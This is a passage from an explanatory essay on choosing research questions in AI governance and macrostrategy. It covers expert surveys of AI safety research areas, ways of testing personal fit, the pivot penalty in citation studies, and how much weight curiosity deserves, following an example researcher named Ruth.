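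The commenter also applied this to a whole field, assuming *logarithmic returns*, which means that each doubling of the total work on a question adds the same amount of value. One more year of work is then worth less the more years people have already put in. For two equally important questions, the best division of effort is the one where an extra year is worth the same on each:

(1 − r) / x = 1 / y, so x = (1 − r) × y

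Here x is the total work on the question that AI may take over from human researchers, and y is the total work on a question that it won't. If the second question deserves 100 researcher-years, the first deserves 50 when r is 50 per cent and 10 when r is 90 per cent. These totals include past work, so a question that nobody has studied might deserve a few years even when r is 90 per cent, while one that has already had 60 years deserves no more for now when r is 50 per cent.

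An average discount can hide the situations in which the work matters. Research that AI would otherwise make unnecessary is useful mainly if the AI help doesn't come in time, or if nobody trusts it. A researcher who takes up such a question should plan for those situations, for example by writing for a government that has no excellent AI advisers.

The order in which AI capabilities arrive also matters. As *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* explains, AI might help people act wisely over the long term before other AI capabilities change the world's course. If so, people should concentrate on reaching a stable position from which they can use that help. If the other capabilities come first, there is more reason to push hard for tools that help people understand the long term. Predicting the order would be closer to a research project than to a few hours of forecasting. People also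 can't leave this question to later AI systems, because they need the answer to decide which work to leave to those systems.

There is some evidence from 2026 about what AI systems can already do, but little of it measures macrostrategy directly. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,417 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. AI agents research the questions offline in a fixed collection of 15 million documents, then give probabilities. So these systems can find evidence, use it to make a forecast, and leave a record of their reasoning.

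The test measures accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for something that does happen scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The test can detect a difference of 0.004, which in that example is about the gap between forecasting 70 per cent and 70.7 per cent. Liptay and colleagues built it partly because accuracy rankings explain little about why one forecaster beats another.

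Such precision is possible because somebody can look up what happened. Macrostrategy researchers often can't check their own conclusions that way, and would struggle to check an AI system's. A system might become excellent at forecasting elections and company earnings without anyone learning whether its advice about the long term is sound.

AI is already useful for some parts of the work. Podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of a conversation he recorded with Will MacAskill in February 2026 describes ChatGPT as "absurdly useful" for analytic philosophy. This is one experienced philosopher using a tool, so it doesn't show that the tool could choose the questions or judge the answers alone. Being able to work faster might even be a reason for MacAskill to do more philosophy now.

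MacAskill also argued in that conversation that people don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's guesses risks making errors permanent. On this view, researchers can leave the question of what an ideal future looks like until later, but they need to work out now how to keep options open.

80,000 Hours thinks macrostrategy may get easier as researchers gain more information and better AI tools. It still thinks counting on automating the field soon is unwise, because AI is improving unevenly and nobody knows which risks will turn out to be urgent. It recommends that some people look ahead while most work on threats that are already visible. That seems sensible for a field, but Ruth can't use it to decide which group she should be in.

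Waiting is riskier if a problem takes decades to solve. In his collection of short posts, *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai argues that protecting AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness. He also thinks that defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He expects that to take at least several decades, judging by similar fields, and doubts that all such risks can be controlled without a long pause in AI development.

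If Dai is right, f could be high for these problems, because an answer that comes after AI has reshaped society may be too late. But p would be low, since a philosopher who starts today probably won't finish in time. His argument is therefore a stronger case for slowing AI down than for any one person taking up metaphilosophy. It would support starting now if partial progress would be useful, for example by helping people tell good AI philosophy from persuasive nonsense.

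### How far experts agree about importance

A researcher who can't estimate these factors alone might borrow someone else's ratings. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch rated ten areas of AI research. He gave each area scores out of ten for how much it would help prevent existential risk, how much a researcher would learn from it, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective", though he had spent about two years developing the views behind them.

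Critch gave his top helpfulness scores, 8 out of 10, to accountability and to *interpretability*, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. He gave 1 to both preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, and research on making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions. Companies need robust systems to sell products, so he expected them to fund the robustness research anyway. Someone who doubted that companies would do enough of it could reasonably have scored it much higher.

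Critch thought technical research helped most by showing in advance that AI companies could meet demands that governments were likely to make. Companies can more easily call a demand impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away than if they are one year away. So inventing an algorithm before a law existed could matter even if others would have invented it eventually.

Critch also predicted that interpretability's neglect score would fall from 8 out of 10 in 2015 to 2 in 2030, so a student who chose it in 2020 because of his table should check whether it is still neglected before making a career of it. He gave *agent foundations*, the theory of what it means to be a decision-maker, 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

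One person's scores can't show whether experts agree. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers (about 10 per cent) responded. They gave 546 assessments, an average of about five per area.

Respondents used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a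 "promise" score, with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each measure.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
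| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 | 45 |
| Analysing the mathematics of training | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 |

Capability forecasting ranks first, but only three people rated its importance. If a fourth had given it a neutral 3, its average would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to about 19.1, moving it from first to joint fourth. The sixth-placed area's score is less sensitive to a single rating, since 16 people rated it and mostly agreed.

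Experts agreed more about the importance of some areas than others. The survey measured this with variance, which is higher when ratings are more spread out. For detecting hidden capabilities, the variance was 0.38, so ratings typically fell about 0.6 points from the average on a scale from 1 to 5. For verifiable architectures, it was 2.63, so ratings typically fell about 1.6 points from the average. Some experts rated that area very highly and others rated it low, so its average of 3.92 doesn't mean that most thought it fairly important.

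Experts agreed most about evaluating and monitoring AI systems, and disagreed more about how to build safe ones. This might mean that evaluation is the better investment, or that it is easier to picture as a two-year project, which would raise its score on the tractability statement. Controlling access to models ranked near the top for importance but only 44th overall, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. That overall ranking is less relevant to a government with a billion dollars to spend.

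Respondents rated only the areas they chose, so the ranking compares scores from different groups of people. O'Brien and colleagues had mainly invited people whose papers they used as examples of each area. Many respondents may therefore have been rating their own work, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody could check. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable.

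The threshold for harm is also a problem for existential-risk researchers. A respondent who strongly agreed that one area would help prevent an accident that kills 200 people, and that another would help prevent extinction, would give both a 5. The survey also left out governance research, and it had too few responses to rank work on preventing AI from concentrating power or on testing whether AI can automate its own development. Ruth can't conclude that those topics matter less. The promise score also leaves out neglectedness, so an area could rank highly even if companies were about to fund it generously.

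The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest, but a five-point scale more or less guarantees this and may make research areas look more alike than they are. Nuño Sempere removed that limit in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022). He asked six researchers he respected from the effective altruism movement to compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, a follow-up, explains that this question is more concrete than asking what a work is worth on its own.

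The six participants ranked the work in broadly the same order but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some of it was. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable work to be worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about four trillion. Another participant, Linch Zhang, valued one of his own posts more highly than others did.

The participants contradicted themselves as well. Misha Yagudin rated one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratings imply that the first was worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared those two directly, he rated the first only 33 times as valuable.

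The task was hard, and each person spent only an hour or two on it. Some weren't sure what "value" meant, and Sempere later decided that he should have told them whether to estimate the difference a work made, its total value or its Shapley value. These can differ completely, as they do for the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture. Still, the works already existed, and estimating the value of future research should be harder. Sempere expected the same six people to influence several million dollars in grants.

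The huge ranges may be correct. One commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a stub wiki article and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, arguing that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined factor of 100 billion. Another commenter cited an argument that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of five. It is easy to reach the larger figure by multiplying several uncertain ratios, which Ruth's formula also does.

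She estimated that her deadline question was 19 times as valuable as her definitions question. Yagudin's two figures for the same pair of works differed by a factor of 12, so she should correct for noise before trusting that ratio. She can also check the guess that contributes most to it, that the drafters won't change their definition. If she is already phoning the lawyer about the deadline, she can ask about that too.

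## Testing personal fit

When Ruth gave herself a 0.3 chance of answering the deadline question, she was guessing about herself as well as the question. An aviation-safety investigator with the same records might have a 0.5 chance, and a philosopher 0.1. Fit accounts for the difference, and Ruth can test hers in a few weeks.

Fit compares Ruth with the other people likely to take up the question, and the reference entry *personal fit* expresses it as a ratio of productivity. She may work four times as fast on reporting law as a philosopher would, but if most of those other people are regulatory lawyers too, her fit is only about 1. *How to find the right career for you*, by 80,000 Hours, adds that fit means how well someone would do if they worked at it, so what Ruth doesn't know yet counts against her only if she can't learn it in time.

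### What fit consists of

Skills take years to build, but people can often learn the facts they need for one question in weeks or months. Ruth can read a statute and see which parts a regulator could enforce. She doesn't know how aviation authorities handle early warnings, but she could learn that by November. A question that needed advanced statistics would be harder for her to prepare for.

Working style is harder to judge from a CV. At a law firm, partners and clients set the questions and deadlines, so someone who did well there has learnt little about how well they'd work alone on a vague question with no deadline.

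A researcher's situation, including their supervisor and data, affects the result as much as their skill does. Effective Thesis calls this "situational fit" in *Navigating Your Undergrad or Masters Topic Choice* and tells students to check that they can get the data before they settle on a topic. If regulators keep the incident records secret, Ruth's legal skill won't help her much. A good team can also make someone look better than they are. 80,000 Hours mentions a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm hired them.

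Personal fit also depends on persistence, and Ruth has reason to doubt that she would keep going on the question that bores her. Interest probably helps people persist, though it predicts performance only weakly.

Skill and working style mostly carry over from one question to another, while knowledge and access mostly don't. Suppose Ruth makes no progress on the space question. She might be unable to work alone on vague problems, which would rule out most of macrostrategy, or she might just not know enough international property law, which would rule out very little. She can't tell which from one failed attempt, so she should try a second vague question in an area she knows well.

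### Karnofsky's test

Karnofsky thought that his research questions were extraordinarily hard, but that people could find out fairly easily whether they might make progress on one. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* sets out a six-stage way to test this on a single question.

| What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|
| Imagine having the basic background and a full day free to work on the question | You have no idea what you would do |
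| Read just enough to start thinking and writing about it | You hate the reading, make no progress after several tries, or keep reading without getting closer to starting |
| Take a free day and do at least two hours of focused work that gets you a little further | You can't, and another couple of days go the same way |
| Free up four weeks and do about 60 hours of focused work | You fall short, or don't start to feel that you can do this work and are getting somewhere |
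| Spend several months on a rough draft that argues for one useful point | No fixed rule |
| Ask other people in the field for feedback | No fixed rule |

Karnofsky considers four focused hours a pretty good day for someone new to this work, and two hours a day at the lower end. He gets to 60 hours by assuming three hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks. At two hours a day, the total would be 40. He'd also accept an uneven pace, such as four hours a week for three weeks followed by seven hours a day for a week, which comes to 61.

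He expects most people to stop at the free day or earlier, before they have had to leave a job or spend a huge amount of time. The reading takes longer than the other early stages, but it doesn't need whole days set aside. The four weeks are harder to arrange because most people need leave or funding.

The imagined day tests whether someone can turn a question into tasks. It will wrongly reject people who would work well once a colleague suggested a method. The reading stage tests whether they can start work before they feel ready, and people who love reading may fail it because they keep reading instead.

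The free day and the four weeks mainly test persistence. They don't test the quality of the work, because researchers judge their own progress, and a researcher absorbed in a mistaken idea will still feel that the work is moving forward. Only outside feedback is likely to catch the mistake, and in Karnofsky's order that feedback comes after several months of work.

Ruth can ask for feedback much earlier. Suppose she spends one free day on each question. On the space question, she writes happily for six hours and finishes an essay. On incident reporting, she manages three tiring hours and produces a table of five aviation reports, with the date someone acted on each. If she only counted hours, she'd choose space. She then sends each day's work to someone who knows the subject. The reader of the table asks for ten more rows, while the reader of the essay says she has misunderstood the main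 treaty. This feedback is a better guide than her enjoyment, although one bad day doesn't prove that she could never do good work on space.

A commenter asked Karnofsky why he put so little emphasis on experience in governance organisations. He agreed that experience would help people a lot in the actual work, but said they could test their fit without much of it. He thought some exposure was important, perhaps through conversations with insiders, but that several years inside a key institution weren't always necessary. So someone could fail the test because they lack background that a few conversations would have given them.

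80,000 Hours recommends its own series of "cheap tests", which puts conversations before projects. It starts with a few hours of reading, then a talk with someone in the field, another with a friend who can give an outside view, and talks with three more people who do the work. It then suggests a project of one to four weeks, followed by commitments of 2 to 24 months. This order seems better for Ruth, since she could find out in one phone call that the records are secret.

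No test of personal fit is very accurate. 80,000 Hours reports a reanalysis of a century of research on how well employers' selection tests predict job performance. Structured interviews predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for short work samples, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for, so structured interviews accounted for about 18 per cent and work samples for about 11 per cent.

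These figures cover only ordinary jobs and the first couple of years. They also come from people who had already applied and were probably a reasonable fit, so the correlations are lower than they would be among people in general. Karnofsky's test is like a very long work sample, which should make it more predictive, but candidates judge most of the work themselves. 80,000 Hours suggests asking at least five experts to predict how well you would do and averaging their answers. Karnofsky notes that people might want to try several of his questions before giving up on all of them.

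### How much researchers differ

Testing personal fit matters mainly because some people achieve far more than others. 80,000 Hours cites a study of several fields in which the top 10 per cent of people made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50 per cent made about 15 per cent. In a field of 100 people who make 100 contributions in total, the top ten would average 5 each and the bottom fifty 0.3 each, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

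Effective Thesis goes further in *Choosing a research direction to suit you*, claiming that a researcher who would be average in one field could easily have more than 10 times the impact in a field where they're near the top 10 per cent. That looks optimistic on these figures. The person in the middle makes between 0.3 and 0.9 contributions, so the top ten average about 6 to 17 times as many, but someone who only just gets into the top ten makes fewer than that average. The study also counted contributions without weighing how much each one mattered.

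Some of the gap is luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. Their model is:

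c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations, and p is the potential of the project, which counts as luck in this model because everyone draws it from the same distribution. Q belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout their career. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Qs of about 10, 3.3 and 1.5. For 95 per cent of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q changed between the two halves of their career by no more than chance would predict.

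Sinatra and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q on a logarithmic scale, so Q accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between single papers (0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93)). Luck averages out as papers accumulate. On the same assumptions, Q accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in two-paper averages and 82 per cent in twenty-paper averages. Ruth may write only two papers during her fellowship, so their citations would be a poor test of her fit even if citations measured what she cares about.

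The model can't show that Q is talent. Q may include research taste, because a physicist who always chose projects with twice the usual potential would have twice the Q. It may also reflect a good university or a large subfield, and Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where it comes from. People who left physics early, perhaps because it suited them badly, aren't in the main sample.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that a model that leaves out talent gives similar results. In his simulation, scientists copy citations from each other's reference lists, and are more likely to copy a citation if the cited author already has many. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In more than half of his simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations were purely random, the chance of this would be only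 0.2 per cent. So early luck can look like a lasting difference in ability.

Copying does happen, as when a reference that a publisher had invented to show authors the correct format picked up 400 citations. Simkin also found only 22 of 60 Fields medallists, and 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, another top award in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was missing. But citations aren't meaningless, since 27 per cent of the Abel winners made the list, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of mathematicians.

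Even if Q does measure ability, it describes differences between people, and Ruth is choosing between questions. If her Q were the same whatever she worked on, fit would matter for whether she should do research at all, but it would hardly affect which question she should pick. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* can't show whether Q stays the same across such different fields, because physicists with long careers in physics journals rarely make a jump as large as the one from law to space governance. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) also points out that the model captures differences between people better than changes within one person's career.

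### The pivot penalty

A better way to find out whether the question matters is to look at researchers who changed direction. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals an author cited in a new paper with those the author had cited before. The less the two sets overlap, the larger the "pivot".

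Papers that moved further from their authors' earlier work were less likely to rank among the top 5 per cent most cited for their field and year. About 7 per cent of the papers that moved least reached that level, compared with about 2 per cent of those that moved most. The pattern held across fields and career stages, and among both more and less productive researchers.

This doesn't prove that changing direction made the work worse, because researchers may move when their old work is going badly and might have done poorly anyway. To address this, Hill and colleagues also looked at outside shocks, including the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave people in many fields a sudden reason to move. They found a penalty there too, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to researchers who were already struggling. But people still chose whether to work on Covid and how far to move, so the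 pandemic didn't create a true experiment.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an expert review of an earlier version, raises other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. For example, a researcher's first paper in a new area might do badly and the fifth very well. The evaluator also thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, and questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field. If Ruth compares reporting rules in aviation, she'll cite engineering journals for the first time and appear to have made a large pivot, even though she is still doing regulatory law.

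Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece, treats the penalty as evidence of bias against researchers who explore beyond their field. Its author had worked on a study of how the pandemic changed the prison population in the United States. A colleague called the study "very cool" but couldn't see what it had to do with the author's expertise. This one remark doesn't show that people cite outsiders less than their work deserves, but citation counts can't easily separate bias from weaker work either.

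If people who change fields do weaker work, Ruth is less likely to reach a usable answer, so p in her earlier estimate should be lower. If their work is just as good but readers ignore it, p stays the same and q falls, because the committee is less likely to act on what she finds. She could address the second problem by writing with an aviation expert whom the committee already trusts.

### Whether the penalty applies to a young field

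Staying with a topic can also reduce a researcher's impact when the field is changing rapidly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers authors at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, during the rise of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Authors who kept to their existing topics had less impact than those who moved. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic from the same year shrank the gap by just a fifth or so, so the conferences' growing preference for deep learning doesn't seem to explain most of it.

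The result is less solid than it sounds, because in a smaller sample, persistence in one year had no clear relationship with impact two years later. The authors who moved also stayed within machine learning, so they could still use much of what they knew about running experiments and writing for those conferences. Hill and colleagues included much bigger changes of topic. Leaving a fading topic within one's field could therefore be wise even if leaving the field is harmful.

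AI governance and macrostrategy are so young that many people in them trained in something else. A newcomer to AI incident reporting may be competing with people who started last year, rather than with people who have spent 20 years on the subject, as in particle physics. In 2022, Karnofsky thought that within a year a talented, dedicated generalist with no background in AI could reach the level of the 25 people who were then the world's most broadly knowledgeable on AI alignment. He hoped the bar would be quite a bit higher by the end of the year. It is almost certainly higher now that about 600 people do technical safety research.

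A lack of experts makes a newcomer look better by comparison, but it doesn't make the question easier. Suppose a typical newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of answering some question, and so does Ruth. Her fit is 1, but she'll probably fail. With few experts, there are also fewer people who can correct her mistakes. In physics, a referee might catch a beginner's error within weeks, but in macrostrategy it could go unnoticed for years, especially if the paper is well written.

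Some questions in a young field also depend heavily on older fields. Ruth's legal training should carry over well to the parts of AI incident reporting that resemble older reporting schemes, but it will help much less with deciding whether two failures of an AI system had the same cause.

### Students and established researchers

Besides testing fit, a thesis can teach a student a method and introduce them to a good supervisor, even if the research doesn't succeed. Effective Thesis advises undergraduates and master's students who want a research career to prioritize skills and supervision over working on a pressing problem, because they'll probably be able to switch when they choose a PhD topic. It also suggests talking to at least one of a supervisor's current or past students before deciding.

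Students also have longer to use what they learn. If a four-week trial leads someone to a better choice and raises the value of their remaining work by 1 per cent, a student with 40 years ahead gains the equivalent of about 21 weeks of work. A researcher with five years left gains less than three weeks, which is less time than the trial takes, and should probably run a shorter one.

But switching discipline at the PhD stage has drawbacks. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) compares PhD applicants and students who changed discipline with those who didn't, using three measures of how far each had moved. An average pivot was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points lower. That difference is small for a programme that admits half its applicants, but it is about a tenth of the chance of admission at one that admits 10 per cent. Among students who enrolled,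 an average pivot was also associated with a graduation rate about 11 per cent lower at any given time.

Among about 9,000 students, those who had changed discipline were not clearly more likely to reach the top fifth of their year for publications or citations. This evidence doesn't support accepting these drawbacks for a small chance of a brilliant result. This study can't establish causation either, because students who change discipline may differ from those who stay in ways that also affect their results.

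For PhD students who want to stay in academia, Effective Thesis puts more weight on publications and suggests looking for the most impressive supervisor available, even one who works in a different area. It also warns that a thesis can lock someone into a subfield, which in its experience happens more in economics, psychology and engineering than in philosophy or the life sciences. Following a supervisor into a different area is therefore riskier for an economist than for a philosopher. An economist who wants to work on AI governance could ask a few people in the department whether they know anyone who changed topic after the PhD.

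Established researchers need publications less, so Effective Thesis thinks they can choose more by expected impact. They also know more about their general ability. A physicist with 20 papers can estimate their own Q to within about 10 per cent. But their record comes from working on old questions with old colleagues, and they may trust it too much on a new question. Seniority doesn't seem to remove the pivot penalty, which appears at every career stage.

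A student and a professor should look for different things in a trial. 80,000 Hours suggests comparing yourself with people who have similar experience, and looking at how fast you're improving instead of how good you are now. If a student's first policy memo takes 20 hours and the second, equally good, takes 12, the improvement matters more than either number. A professor with a two-year grant has less time to improve, so their current level matters more. They can skip most of the general test and work on whatever is new to them.

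Ruth is somewhere in between, since she has practised law for years but has never analysed a safety record. She doesn't need to test whether she can read statutes, and if the lawyer needs her evidence by 1 February, she can't spare four weeks for a separate trial. She can begin with the aviation records, the part she is least sure about, and count October as both the trial and the first month of the project. At the end of the month, she should show her analysis to an accident investigator. If the investigator finds mistakes that she can't learn to avoid by Christmas, she'll need a co-author or a different question.

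## How much weight to give curiosity

On her two trial days, Ruth spent six happy hours on the space question and three tiring ones on incident reports. She now has to decide how much that difference should count. People who recommend following curiosity usually argue that it keeps researchers working, that it leads them to gaps others have missed, or that nobody can foresee which questions will prove useful. Each argument is right in some circumstances, but none applies to every question someone might be curious about.

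### Interest and effort

*AGI safety career advice*, a guide to work on making very advanced AI safe, recommends choosing between research, engineering, politics and other routes mainly by personal fit, which it describes as a combination of "what you're really good at and what you really enjoy". But the guide is for people who already think this work is the best way to have a big impact. They decided what matters before considering what they enjoy, and Ruth hasn't decided that yet.

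*Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026), a short book about how scientists can decide what to pursue, discusses an example from the philosopher Will Fleisher that helps show what kind of reason enjoyment is. Sammy, a scientist, is choosing between two labs that work on different but equally viable theories. She is more productive when she eats sandwiches, and one lab is closer to a sandwich shop. Fleisher thinks this is the wrong kind of reason to pursue that lab's theory because it is so weak. If Sammy considered every reason this weak, she would never finish deciding, and if she considered only this one, she would give it too much weight.

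Fischer replies that a practical reason could count if it made a large enough difference to how much a scientist discovers. Even then, it would be a reason to work at that lab, not a merit of the theory, which would be no less interesting to science if the shop closed.

Ruth's enjoyment is like the sandwiches, but its effect is much larger because it doubled her working day. That is a good reason for her to lean towards the space question. It is no reason for a funder to think the question more important, or for a colleague who finds space law dull to work on it.

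The effect of curiosity on Ruth's work is also limited. If she puts in twice the hours, her chance of a usable answer might double at best, and will probably rise by less, because later hours tend to add less than early ones. She estimated that the deadline question was worth about 19 times as much as the definitions question. Even if she loved the definitions question and doubled her chance of answering it, the deadline question would still be worth more than nine times as much.

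Interest matters more if boredom would make a researcher give up. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a bored researcher has a 10 per cent chance of quitting each month and an interested one has a 2 per cent chance.

| Length of project | Bored researcher finishes | Interested researcher finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 66% | 92% |
| 36 months | 2% | 48% |

Interest makes someone about 1.4 times as likely to finish a four-month project and more than 20 times as likely to finish a three-year one. So someone choosing a thesis topic should care much more about boredom than someone choosing a winter project.

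Most people can finish a job they aren't curious about when somebody needs it by a known date, and Ruth's lawyer is waiting for evidence by 1 February. Nobody is waiting for an answer about other star systems, so Ruth would have to rely on her own interest to keep working on that question.

Even strong evidence that people do better in occupations that interest them wouldn't settle Ruth's choice, because both of her questions belong to the same occupation. Someone who loves research can still hate reading reporting forms. Interest in a single question can also grow quickly after the first useful result or disappear quickly when the hard part begins. Ruth's two trial days are more relevant to her decision, but two days provide limited evidence.

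### Curiosity as a way to find gaps

The case that curiosity can help find important gaps is clearest in some theoretical work on AI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of describing how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. The usual models assume that the agent stands outside its environment, can model that environment in every detail and never has to think about itself. These assumptions are nearly true of a chess program, since no move on the board can damage the computer it runs on, but not of a robot that has to plan its own repairs. The robot is part of the world it has to model, and its model has to fit inside that world.

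*Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the conclusion to a series of posts on the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends studying these puzzles without tying most of them to a specific danger. For example, MIRI isn't worried that some future system will cause a disaster by being "too Bayesian", meaning too faithful to the standard rules of probability.

MIRI argues that the basic concepts people use to think about agents fail in realistic settings, which suggests that they are the wrong concepts. If developers still rely on those concepts when they build very powerful systems, they will struggle to understand what they have built. MIRI also thinks that developers are unlikely to clear up most of the confusion just by making systems more capable, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, which required no understanding of how agents work.

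Curiosity helps here because it pulls people towards what they don't understand. Someone thinking only about practical impact may accept a shaky premise to reach a firm conclusion sooner, while a curious person is more likely to go back and check it. MIRI recommends working from curiosity "at times" but says curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for favouring these problems.

Curiosity may not have led researchers to the problems in the first place. Garrabrant has said that they are mostly the ones his colleagues had earlier presented as things they wished they understood about aligning AI. He didn't think this was a coincidence, because the people who first identified them were looking for mysteries connected with AI. The series is therefore better evidence for following curiosity within an important area than for using it to choose the area.

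A critic can also object that work like this isn't subject to any test of importance, because a researcher who doesn't have to connect a puzzle to a danger can defend almost any puzzle by saying that the concepts are confused. Under *Embedded Agents*, the first post in the series, a reader asked roughly what percentage of the AI safety problem the topic represented and what the other major parts were. The reply was explicitly a partial description and made no recommendations. A funder dividing ten researchers between topics needs at least a rough percentage, even though nobody could give an exact one.

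This work can't be tested quickly by naming someone who would act differently on the answer, but critics can test it more slowly. They can check whether the old concepts fail in realistic cases, and whether other researchers are already fixing them for commercial reasons. After some years, it would count against the research if people who analyse real AI systems had tried the new concepts and found no use for them. MIRI acknowledges that the arguments about whether AI needs these insights are long, and it doesn't try to settle them in the essay.

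How much Ruth can rely on her curiosity to find important questions depends on how often it misleads her. Suppose that 5 out of 100 questions hide a serious gap, and that she is curious about 3 of those 5 and 19 of the other 95. If she picks at random from the 22 questions that interest her, she has a 14 per cent chance of finding a gap, compared with 5 per cent if she picks from all 100. That nearly triples her chances, but she will still be wrong about six times in seven. If she were curious about only one of the five, her curiosity wouldn't help, because she would be drawn to questions with and without a serious gap at the same rate.

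She doesn't know these numbers, and memory is unreliable here because people easily convince themselves that whatever fascinates them also matters. To estimate them, she would have to write down which questions gripped her and later check how each one turned out.

### Unforeseen uses

The argument from unforeseen use goes further than the other two because it could undermine the idea of ranking questions at all. Polanyi defended it with the example of relativity, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend made a similar point about scientific theories. Feyerabend thought it was backwards to demand some guarantee of success before pursuing an idea, since only the research itself could provide one.

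Jamie Shaw, another philosopher whom Fischer discusses, turned this into an *equivalence principle* that all research proposals are equally viable candidates for success. If that is right, choosing between them is a matter of taste, so Ruth may as well follow her own.

Shaw applies the principle only to what he calls "luxury science", research with no deadline set by a practical or moral need. One of his examples is testing for the radiation that black holes should give off. He excludes "urgent science", such as developing a vaccine during a pandemic. He supports the distinction with studies that compare reviewers' scores with the work's later outcomes, such as citations or policy uptake. On his reading, the scores have some predictive value for periods under five years but not for longer ones.

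Ruth's deadline question is urgent in this sense, and her space question is a luxury. So even if Shaw is right, Ruth has no reason to treat all her options as equal. She can rank questions about the reporting bill, though she might struggle to rank questions about distant galaxies.

Fischer thinks Shaw draws the line in the wrong place, because foundational research has deadlines too. If a project takes so long that nobody can build a career on it, everyone may leave and the results may never arrive. If Europe's physicists don't build a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, their current particle accelerator, young researchers may have no large experiment to train on. These are good reasons to think delay is harmful, but they don't show that anyone can predict which foundational project will succeed. Fischer accepts that success is harder to predict in foundational research, and thinks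 this is because there is no well-defined need to meet.

Philosophers have suggested several signs of promise that a researcher can look for in advance. Larry Laudan recommended pursuing whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest. This can explain why chemists were right to take up John Dalton's atomic theory while an older theory still had much more support. Atomism gave them an active programme of measuring relative atomic weights. But a new idea has no rate of progress yet, so the first people to work on it can't use this sign. The rate also depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks slow if the period starts after the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but very successful if it includes the twentieth century.

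Laurie Anne Whitt proposed looking at a theory's analogies. A useful analogy starts from something well understood and well supported by evidence, matches the new case precisely, and has parts nobody has explored. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system met all four conditions. Ruth can use these conditions to compare her questions. Aviation reporting is well documented, and a near miss in the air is fairly similar to a near miss with an AI system. The deep seabed treaty is also well documented, but it matches settlements around other stars much less closely, because it governs states that can send inspectors within weeks.

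These signs don't add up to a score. Fischer describes the worth of pursuing a research project, R, with a simple formula:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

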